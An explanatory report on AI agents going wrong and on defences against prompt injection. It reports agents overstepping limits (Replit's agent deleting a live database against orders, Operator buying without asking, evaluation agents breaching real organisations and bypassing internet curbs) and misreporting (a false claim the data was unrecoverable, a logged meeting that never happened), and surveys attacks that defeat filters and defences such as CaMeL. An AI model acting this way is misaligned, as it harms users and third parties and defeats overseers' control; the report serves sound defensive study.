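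The oddest episode began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. By the next morning, it was promising to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it repeatedly emailed Anthropic's security team. It then logged a meeting with that team that never took place, at which someone had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. After that it worked normally again. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or why it stopped.

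#### What improved in the second phase

Anthropic blamed many of the losses on missing tools and on training that makes Claude too willing to please. It made many changes for the second phase, including running the shop with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's December follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes much better business results. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

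Some of the new tools dealt directly with earlier mistakes. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, which made it less likely to sell below cost. It could also collect payment before ordering and keep track of customers in a dedicated system. Before quoting a price or a delivery date, it had to check both with its research tools, a simple procedure that Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but both became more realistic.

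A second agent, added as a manager, was less useful. Financial decisions needed the approval of this "CEO", called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Seymour approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the business still lost some of the money it had saved. On some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

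Anthropic suggests that the manager failed because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its blind spots. Doug and Mira had the same trouble when they confirmed each other's faulty identity check. A company that wants a second agent to approve refunds should be wary of using another copy of the first. An agent that designed and ordered custom merchandise worked better, perhaps because it had a separate job and left Claudius to sell food and drinks.

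Anthropic replaced the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period and kept adjusting them, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Anthropic also notes that its employees had grown tired of haggling, which would have reduced the discounts even if Claudius had stayed the same. The customers were an AI company's own staff testing its own product, so the sales figures are a weak guide to how the agent would do in an ordinary shop.

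#### What still failed

Claudius handled honest business much better in the second phase, but people could still mislead it. One employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the organisation had voted on a name for the CEO agent. Claudius believed him, then confused naming the CEO with choosing one and announced that a colleague called Mihir was the new chief executive. Anthropic's staff had to restore the CEO agent, Seymour.

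In other cases, the agents overlooked rules that nobody had told them. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee mentioned a 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour. It had no authority to employ anyone, and the pay was below California's minimum wage.

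Anthropic later let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test both versions of the shop, and the reporters also found ways to get free goods. The company hadn't added any special defences against manipulation, so the test shows what better tools and procedures achieve without such defences. Even in the second phase, Claudius couldn't pay for stock itself and had to ask a person before every purchase, whereas the refund agent can send out up to $200 at a time without asking anyone.

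## What harm have agents caused without an attacker?

An agent can do damage even when nobody tricks it. The customer with the kettle may be honest and her records correct, and the support agent could still pay her twice. Agents have caused such damage to people who gave them ordinary jobs, and also while developers were training and testing new models. The cases from training and testing are more alarming, but they are a poor guide to ordinary products because developers often test with safeguards off and set tasks that no customer would.

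### Ordinary use

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs applications from plain-language requests. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app, and the agent had access to the app's live database. By his own public account, he told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him the data couldn't be recovered, but he was able to restore it.

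Lemkin's order to change nothing was only text in the agent's prompt, so the agent still had permission to write to the database. WitnessAI, which sells controls for AI agents, adds that nobody had to confirm the deletion and that nothing stopped the agent from treating it as a fix for a user interface bug.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident catastrophic and announced that the company would automatically separate the database developers experiment on from the one with real data. He also promised better rollback, a one-click restore and a mode in which the agent only plans. The separation is probably the most useful change, because an agent that can reach only the experimental copy can't delete the real records, however it interprets its instructions.

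Agents have made unauthorised purchases, which can't be undone from a backup the way a deleted database can. In the best-known case, in February 2025, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, to find cheap eggs for delivery. He had logged it in to a grocery-delivery account with a stored payment card. Operator was supposed to ask before buying anything, but it ordered a dozen eggs without asking, for about $31, much of which was delivery and other charges. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had fallen short.

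A 2026 case at Meta shows that an agent can cause harm without touching the system that fails. *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a register kept by the access-control vendor Oso, describes an agent that gave technical advice its user hadn't approved. A second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours unauthorised engineers could open internal systems that stored sensitive company and user data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said nobody had mishandled user data.

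Tighter permissions on the agent wouldn't have prevented the exposure, because a person carried out the step that caused it. The engineer involved proposed that agents ask permission before acting on someone's behalf and that internal forums label AI-generated content more clearly. Oso also lists a complaint from a customer of the web-hosting company Vercel that an agent had deployed unknown code from GitHub without approval.

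### Training and evaluation

Developers test how well their most capable models can hack, partly to decide how to release them. During one such test in July 2026, OpenAI's models reached the open internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (The Space Lab, *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google*, 2026). METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

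Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, said in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that OpenAI "had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this". OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

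Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the working systems of real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the disclosure to 30 July and the earliest of these tests to April.

Anthropic mainly blamed the test software and its own operations. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. One model also published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

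The fullest list of outsiders affected by such incidents comes from the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. It includes forms on a US State Department website and several companies that the developers haven't named. The delays before anyone noticed, confirmed or reported an incident were often long:

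| Developer | What its agent did | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that pays health benefits | 84 days until OpenAI notified Australia |
| Anthropic | Sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia | 72 days until detection |
| Google | Breached three companies | About four months until Google confirmed it |

Accounts of the Australian case differ. ITPro describes it as the hacking of a national healthcare database, which sounds much more serious than a breach of a web portal. It also says the agent was doing research at the time. If it was, the risk extends beyond tests in which a model is told to hack something.

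By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a broader pause of training, testing and other tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) links the pause to the visits to US government websites. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) instead gives the trigger as a training run on 20 September in which an agent contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

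These incidents are some evidence of what capable agents will do to finish a task, but less of how often a support agent would do it. Korman thinks an agent that chats back and forth with a user is unlikely to commit a crime in the background. He thinks the risk rises dramatically when someone gives an agent a long task with a goal that is hard to reach, then leaves it unsupervised. Answering one refund email is a short task, and an agent that can't finish it can pass the case to staff.

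### The UK tests

Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* summarises a 4 August 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In July, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge for agents 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real online projects or people. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but the project's maintainer refused it. Investigators found no resulting harm.

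The rate in this test was 8.2% (10 of 122 runs), which isn't a failure rate for products. The institute wanted to see the most the models could do, so it gave them internet access and disabled some of the providers' usual safeguards. It also chose a task that involves attacking computers. A support agent with its provider's safeguards in place and no open internet access would work under very different conditions. Even in this test, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, assuming the runs were independent.

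The institute also changed its own practice. By 1 October, it had described more layers of network isolation, real-time monitoring and safer test design, and acknowledged that nobody should rely on a single layer.

### What is a control incident?

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. A recent executive order tells US agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

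The document defines a control incident, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the wording. An event has to meet three conditions:

1. One or more agents take significant actions.
2. The actions are uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take them.
3. The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed, explicitly or implicitly, to set the limits of the task or to keep humans in oversight.

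A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but didn't become one. US law already defines a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's systems. But a control incident needn't involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders.

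Applied to the support agent, the definition would work roughly like this:

| Event | Control incident? |
|---|---|
| The agent splits a $300 refund into two payments of $150 to avoid staff approval | Yes, if $300 counts as significant |
| The agent tries this, but the payment system rejects both payments | Probably a near-miss |
| A fraudster's email persuades the agent to split the refund | No, because an adversary directed it |
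| The agent misreads an order number and refunds the wrong customer $40 | Unclear, since it breaks the refund policy by mistake and no control fails |

The Replit deletion fits the definition well, because Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. The egg purchase also fits, unless $31 is too small an amount to be significant. The wrong refund in the last row is the hardest to classify, and it is also the most common kind of error for a support desk. A company that recorded only control incidents could therefore miss most of its losses from the agent.

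The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying the practices mainly concern agents that are still "pre-deployment", with reduced safeguards or in other high-risk, non-public systems. The agencies didn't write the definition with support desks in mind. The practices are voluntary and may also apply to deployers.

### Does the definition overlook the victims?

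Mitiga's chief operating officer estimates in TechRadar that about half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party. The victims he lists were companies and public bodies that were not training or testing an advanced agent at the time and may never have heard of the test. The guidance tells developers how to prepare for, detect and recover from an incident, but it gives victims no comparable instructions.

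The ten practices do give victims some attention. Three deal with reporting, and one of those asks developers to notify anyone whose systems their agents compromised, including third parties that weren't the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own response teams. But victims can't control when the notice comes.

He points out that companies typically keep logs for 90 days. A victim notified after 84 days, as in the Australian case, would have six days before its logs from the first day were deleted. If notified after four months, it would have lost those logs and would have to rely on the developer's account of what the agent had done.

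He also objects to how the definition treats prompt injection. If hostile text makes an agent send out customer records, the definition doesn't count the event as a control incident, because an adversary directed the action. The agencies have reason to exclude such cases, since an agent that followed an attacker's instructions needs a different investigation from one that exceeded its task unprompted. But an investigator may not know at first which of the two happened, and the harm to the customer is the same either way.

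He also objects that the guidance names four layers to monitor (the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network) but omits the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga sells security services to the kind of company he describes as neglected, so he has an interest in this gap, but the 84-day delay is a problem regardless.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response. One part of the update would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm, potentially including a mistaken refund.

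### Who counts the incidents?

Security companies have compiled most of the public tallies, and they sell products that prevent or detect such incidents. Each of them counts something different:

| Source of the count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold Security | Harmful agent actions that the operator didn't intend, July 2025 to September 2026 | 59 |
| Cyera | Damage to businesses with no outside attacker, September 2023 to May 2026 | 188 |
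| Mitiga's chief operating officer | Unauthorised actions in training or tests at four developers, as disclosed July to October 2026 | About 30 |
| The same, by his own tally | Developers' reports plus other documented instances | Over 80 |

Because the periods and definitions differ, the numbers don't contradict each other, but nobody can add them up or read a trend from them. ITPro also mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic "could be investigating" tens of thousands of security breaches. That number is hard to use without a definition of a breach, because an agent that tries the same address a thousand times might account for one breach or a thousand.

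#### Manifold's 59 incidents

IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that, in Manifold's ledger as of 30 October 2026, the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. By contrast, a bill in the US Senate would give the Pentagon's large AI suppliers 72 hours to report a security incident, though to the government rather than the public.

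The true median is probably longer than 70 days, because the ledger can contain only incidents that somebody has already disclosed. An incident on 1 September 2026 could appear in it on 30 October only if the company disclosed it within 59 days. Later disclosures of incidents from that month will push the median up. The same delay makes the latest months appear to have had fewer incidents than they did.

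The disclosures often leave out what another company would need to know. About 14 of the 59 (24%) fully explained the root cause, and about seven (12%) named the exact model and version. A company that reads about an agent deleting files usually can't tell whether its own agent runs on the same model, or whether the model was at fault.

#### Cyera's 188 cases

According to *AI Agent Security Weekly Issue 19* (mrdecentralize, 2026), Cyera started with 7,200 public reports of AI incidents for *Agent-Inflicted Damage* and verified 344 cases in which an agent had damaged a business. In 188 of these, or 55%, there was no outside attacker, and the agents were carrying out the tasks they had been given.

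mrdecentralize calls this an independent census and concludes that most agent damage has no attacker. Cyera isn't independent, as it sells a product called Agent Guardian, and 55% is a share of the damage that somebody made public. A thief who copies customer records tries to leave no trace, while a deleted database is obvious within minutes, which would make attacks look rarer than they are. Companies may also be readier to admit that a criminal attacked them than that their own agent erased their files. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

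If Cyera checked its cases properly, the count shows that agents have caused damage in many businesses without an attacker. This is stronger evidence than experiments with invited testers can provide, because these agents were doing actual work.

### Why a count isn't a rate

A failure rate needs the number of failures and the number of runs in which a failure could have happened. The ledgers have only the first, and even that is incomplete. The number of incidents in a ledger is roughly a product of four things:

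reported incidents = runs × chance of an incident per run × share that someone notices × share that someone publishes

If companies notice half of all incidents and publish a tenth of those, 59 published incidents represent 1,180 actual incidents. If they notice a tenth and publish a hundredth of those, the total is 59,000. These shares are hypothetical, but no ledger has the data to rule out either pair. Even with the true total, calculating the chance of an incident would require the number of runs.

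This matters most in comparisons between years or products. If published incidents rise from 20 to 50 while companies run ten times as many agents, the number per agent has fallen by three-quarters. A popular product can also have the most published incidents but the lowest rate per agent. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, another vendor's list, states that it doesn't provide base rates. It also separates real harm from researchers' demonstrations of what could go wrong.

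The two evaluation reviews with a known number of runs show how far rates can differ:

| Review | Runs with an incident | All runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 10 | 122 | 8.2% |
| Anthropic | 3 | More than 141,000 | About 0.002% |

The first share is almost 4,000 times the second, but the two aren't a fair comparison of how dangerous the agents were. The institute counted any unauthorised action against a real project or person, while Anthropic counted only access to an organisation's working systems. The institute also allowed internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic's machines had it by mistake. Models in runs without a connection couldn't reach anyone, so the useful denominator would be the number of connected runs, which could be far smaller than 141,000.

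A run isn't a standard unit either. One run of the support agent may take five steps, while a research agent may work for days. A rate per run would make the research agent look worse even if both went wrong equally often per step. The institute's results can also be counted in two ways, as 19 actions or as the 10 runs in which they took place.

### How reporting shapes the record

Anthropic's three breaches became public after it searched its old runs, which it did once OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The cluster of disclosures between July and October 2026 may therefore reflect developers checking their records as much as agents getting worse. If a company hasn't searched its records, its lack of disclosures is weak evidence that nothing happened.

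Publicity also affects which failures in ordinary use get recorded. Fowler writes a newspaper column and Lemkin has a large following, so a $31 grocery bill and a deleted database that was later recovered both became famous. A support agent that pays the wrong customer $40 is unlikely to make the news. Incident records almost certainly omit many small errors like this, which together may cost deployers more than the dramatic failures do.

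Several groups want to make incident reporting more regular. More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, back a proposed framework, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participating companies would have to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. NIST and the NSA invite voluntary reports of control incidents and near-misses.

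Eurasia Review argues for a short standard record that organisations in different countries could share. It would include the agent's task and tools, what the agent did beyond the task, the evidence for that, how it was detected and contained, the effects on third parties, and the conditions for restarting. Such records would make incidents much easier to compare, but they couldn't be used to calculate an incident rate because the proposed list leaves out the number of runs.

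## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

The harm from attacks on an agent is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and the average damage per success. Training and input filters lower the share that succeed. Limits on what the agent can access and where its data can go lower the damage.

A filter that stops 99% of hostile emails in a test may stop far fewer once attackers have learned what it detects. A limit in the payment system applies regardless of how an email is worded, but each new limit also blocks some legitimate requests.

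### Prompts, training and filters

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, designed to beat each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
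|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Training (3) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4) | A separate model looks for hostile text | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| Secret checks (2) | A hidden test shows whether the text has changed the model's behaviour | 76% to 95% for MELON, every case for Data Sentinel |

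Two of these defences, one based on prompting and one on training, mainly target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. The rest target prompt injection. On AgentDojo's fixed list of attacks, two of the prompting defences let through as few as 1%. MetaSecAlign, a training defence, let through 2%, but adaptive attacks on it succeeded 96% of the time.

In most of the attacks, a program proposed hostile texts, scored how close each came to working, and revised the best ones. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. On a selected set of scenarios, the program succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

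These rates describe what a determined attacker can eventually achieve, so they overstate the chance that any one hostile email works. The researchers allowed themselves plenty of computing power, and their program had access to the filters' confidence scores. They also used different tests for different defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove it is the best of the 12.

Nasr and colleagues still see some use for filters, which are easy to add and stop unskilled attackers. A support mailbox probably receives many clumsy attempts, so a filter may be worth having. But combining several filters didn't stop the adaptive attacks. A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is also weak evidence that a defense will stop an attacker who can try again.

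### Ten defences against a weaker attacker

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models against a more ordinary attacker, who doesn't know which defence is in place and sees only whether an attack has worked. A language model has six rounds to improve each attack. Four of the defences limit the agent's actions, a type missing from the 2025 study.

The table gives results for two of the models. Progent checks each tool call against a list of rules. DRIFT holds the agent to a plan based on the user's request. ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as an account number, only if it can trace the value back to the user. CaMeL, explained below, separates planning from reading.

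| Defence | GPT-4o mini: tasks completed | GPT-4o mini: attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.4 mini: tasks completed | GPT-5.4 mini: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 5.1% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 64.9% | 33.4% | 71.9% | 4.6% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
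| ROPE | 59.6% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |

(The tasks-completed columns are for runs without an attack.)

PIGuard blocked every attack on the fixed list, but some new attacks got past it. In one, the hostile text looked like an ordinary bill with a changed payment account and contained no sentence that read as a command. A list of approved accounts would have stopped that payment even if nothing had flagged the text as hostile. PIGuard also removed harmless text that the agent needed, so agents using it completed far fewer tasks even when there was no attack.

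The defences that limit an agent's actions did better on security. Progent and ROPE lowered task success by 3 to 11 percentage points on these two models, much less than CaMeL did. The choice of model also mattered, since only 1.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence.

Small differences in the table mean little because the researchers ran the evaluation only once, on 57 tasks, and a single task changes the completion rate by almost two points. Several of the researchers also developed ROPE.

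Attacks succeeded most often when the user's request was vague. With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, 17.3% of attacks succeeded when the user had specified the action and its details, compared with 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document asked, although the second figure comes from only 24 cases. The support agent's job is similarly vague, because its instructions are to deal with whatever a customer writes.

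### Limits enforced by ordinary software

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) compares the newer defences to a reference monitor, an idea from 1972. A reference monitor must check every action, be safe from tampering by anything it controls, and be small enough for people to verify. A $200 refund limit in the agent's instructions doesn't meet these requirements, because the model may not follow it or an attacker may persuade the model to exceed it. The same limit in the payment tool can meet them if every refund goes through the tool and the agent can't edit the limit.

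Some direct evidence suggests that such checks withstand attacks better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine systems, each with a different defence. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary code to check each reply before sending it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check suits passwords and account numbers, which code can recognise, but it would have done little to protect the private letter that the agent Jarvis sent to a stranger.

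#### Least privilege at the support desk

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. At the support mailbox, software would identify the customer before the model reads the email, then issue a credential that gives access only to that customer's records. A fraudster's search for another customer's record would then fail.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) recommends this kind of restriction for customer-service agents. It depends on reliably identifying the customer. A fraudster can forge the sender's address on an email, so the company would have to either ask customers to log in or send a confirmation link to the address on file.

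Some honest customers would be worse off. Someone who received the kettle as a gift couldn't get help, because the order belongs to the giver. A customer who has lost access to her old email account would also need help from a member of staff.

Limits on an agent have to cover both which tools it may use and the values in each call, such as whose record it opens and which address it writes to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that can only search for and move files but could still move a confidential file to a public folder. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly points out that if a sandbox lets an agent send email, an attacker can make the agent send sensitive data in a message that looks normal.

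### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a strict principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to design an agent around this principle:

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make the model pick a different action from the list |
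| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text, and software holds it to the list | Change the values in a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives an answer in a strict format, such as yes or no | Make the answer about that one document wrong |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never sees outside text, while a second model without tools reads it | Corrupt the second model's answers |
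| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, which software then runs on the untrusted data | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's message from the prompt once the model has turned it into a query | Affect the query, but not the reply written afterwards |

In the dual LLM pattern, the planning model uses labels to refer to text that it can't read. For example, a second model might find an email address in a document, which the software stores under a label such as VAR1. The planning model outputs an instruction to send a message to VAR1, and the software fills in the real address only when it makes the call.

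The patterns also limit what an agent can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss these losses for ten applications but don't measure them. They expect an email assistant to lose little by planning in advance, since its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger's email says. In customer service, the stranger's email is the request, so a hostile email would compromise any plan based on it. They suggest the action selector and context minimisation for that case.

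### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design from 2025, builds on the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns. It also tracks where each piece of data came from, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. For example, an employee might ask an assistant to email her colleague Priya the delivery date from the courier's latest message.

1. A planning model receives the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but not the courier's message. It writes a short program that finds the message, extracts the date, looks up Priya in the company's contacts and sends her the date.
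2. Ordinary software runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs the date, a second model without tools reads the courier's message and returns it.
4. The software labels the date with its source and with who may see it.
5. Before the email goes out, the software checks the tool, the values in the call and their labels against the company's policy. Priya's address came from the contacts list, so the call passes. If the address had come from the courier's message, the software could block the email or ask the employee to approve it.

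If the courier's message included an instruction to forward confidential files, it would have no effect, because the model that reads the message can't call any tools and the model that wrote the program never receives the message. The message could still contain a false date, which Priya would then receive.

CaMeL has other gaps. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels, which reveal information indirectly, for example through whether the program stops with an error. CaMeL also treats everything the user types as trusted, so if the employee pastes a stranger's text into her request, the planning model will treat it as hers. Its policies check one tool call at a time, which *CaMeLoT* finds poorly suited to rules about a whole run, such as requiring every refund to eventually lead to a confirmation email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes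 a related design, reports further holes in how CaMeL tracks data.

### What CaMeL and its alternatives cost

The loss in task success varies widely between tests. Narisetty and colleagues quote the original results for CaMeL, which completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

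Ma and colleagues found much larger losses with CaMeL. Task success fell by 25 percentage points with GPT-5.4 mini and by 40 with GPT-4o mini. DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed more tasks than any other model without a defense (89.5%) but only 38.6% with CaMeL, so even a capable model can lose a lot. The two studies used different models and partly different tasks, so a company considering CaMeL would have to measure the loss on its own work.

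The losses occur partly because the planning model has to write code for tool results it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can look at the result of an order search to find which field holds the price, but CaMeL's planner needs to know this in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that tool descriptions had to specify the format of every result before agents could do reasonably well. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

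This problem is harder for agents that work by looking at a screen, because nobody knows exactly what the screen will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner write a single program with branches for different situations. As the program runs, a second check looks for signs that an attacker has tampered with what the agent sees.

Other tasks can't be done without loosening the defence. *The LLMbda Calculus* found several kinds of such tasks in AgentDojo's banking suite, and its design makes developers state each exception explicitly. Narisetty and colleagues consider these tasks the deepest open problem for this approach. For example, if a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar, the agent has to act on a stranger's text. The support agent also acts on a stranger's text every time it answers an email.

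#### Cheaper limits on tool calls

Progent, the defence that checks each tool call against rules, can be added to an existing agent without rebuilding it. Its developers reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and ran it three times:

| | No defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
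| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack targeted the language model that writes Progent's rules, and it did no better than the ordinary attack. This may be because the adaptive attack was weak, since disguising the harmful action as routine seems to have made the agent less likely to carry it out. With the protection, each task took about 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this approach, and their results haven't been peer reviewed.

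Progent did badly on open-ended tasks. Ma and colleagues also used tasks from *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark designed to test whether defences remain usable in realistic conditions. With GPT-4o mini, an undefended agent completed 46.7% of these tasks, compared with 43.3% with ROPE, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. Progent and DRIFT choose which tools to allow based largely on the user's request. If the request doesn't show that the agent will need to change something, these defences may allow only tools that read data.

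These defences may not hold against every attacker. Narisetty and colleagues warn that developers have tested most of them on fixed lists of attacks, the same way they tested the filters and prompts that later failed. *AutoDojo* goes beyond a fixed list, but it gives its attacker only six rounds. Attacks that stay within what the rules allow also remain possible with any of these defences.

### The refund agent with a fixed list of actions

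The action selector is the simplest of the six patterns to apply to the support mailbox. The company might give its agent four actions: report the status of an order, refund a damaged item, send the returns policy, and pass the case to staff.

1. The customer logs in and writes her message.
2. The model reads it and returns one action and, if needed, an order number. It has no other way to affect the company's systems.
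3. Ordinary software checks that the order belongs to this customer, that the item arrived in the last 30 days, that the refund is $200 or less and that nobody has refunded it already.
4. The software makes the payment and sends a standard reply containing the amount. The model never sees the order or the payment record.

If a fraudster asks for another customer's address, the model can't provide it, because no action returns an address and the software opens only the fraudster's own orders. At most, he can falsely claim that something he bought arrived broken and get a refund.

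The agent can no longer handle many ordinary requests:

| The customer's message | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Order 5512, the kettle arrived cracked." | The agent refunds $40 |
| "My kettle is cracked", with no order number | The software has to ask her to choose from a list of her orders |
| "I'd prefer a replacement." | The case goes to staff, because no action covers it |
| "Refund whichever of my two kettles cost more." | The case goes to staff, because the model can't see the prices |
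| "Why did I get $35 back when I paid $40?" | The case goes to staff, because the answer is in the payment record |
| "See the courier's damage report, attached." | The case goes to staff if the decision depends on the report |

The company can recover some of these by adding actions, such as one that orders a replacement. But each new action needs its own checks, and a long list starts to resemble the original agent. The pattern makes most sense if a few kinds of request account for most of the mail, which the company can check by sorting last month's emails.

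### Limiting the damage from honest mistakes

The model can still choose the wrong order when an honest customer has bought two kettles. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list controls for such errors, including automatic checks, rollback and rules for handing a case to a person. They suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted program. They don't measure how much any of these controls helps, so the argument for them is based mainly on how they work.

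#### Checking the result

After a refund, software can check the payment record to confirm that the order has exactly one refund, which went to the card used for the purchase and doesn't exceed the price. If any check fails, the case goes to a person before the customer gets a reply. Writing the reply from the payment record would also prevent the agent from announcing a refund that never happened.

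Such checks cost little to run, but they can be wrong, like the check in the mock airline that failed in almost every case its developers audited. They also can't detect anything the database doesn't record, such as whether the kettle is really cracked.

#### Safe retries

The usual way to prevent a second refund after a timeout is to attach a unique reference to the refund request. If the payment system receives the same reference twice, it returns the first result and doesn't pay again.

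The framework has to create this reference from details of the case, such as the order number and the item. If the model generates a new reference for each attempt, the payment system will treat the second attempt as a new refund.

#### Reversible actions

The company could hold each refund for an hour so that an automated check or an employee can still cancel it. Most customers wouldn't notice the delay. It could also hold outgoing emails for a few minutes, and back up its databases so that it can undo changes to them.

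Undoing an agent's actions works much better for money and records than for privacy, because a company can't undo the disclosure once a stranger has read a customer's order history.

#### Spending limits

A limit of $200 per refund doesn't limit the total an agent can pay out. A company that receives 1,000 valid requests a day, averaging $40 each, pays out $40,000 a day and might set a daily cap of $50,000. An agent that starts making mistakes could still cost the company $10,000 on top of an ordinary day's refunds.

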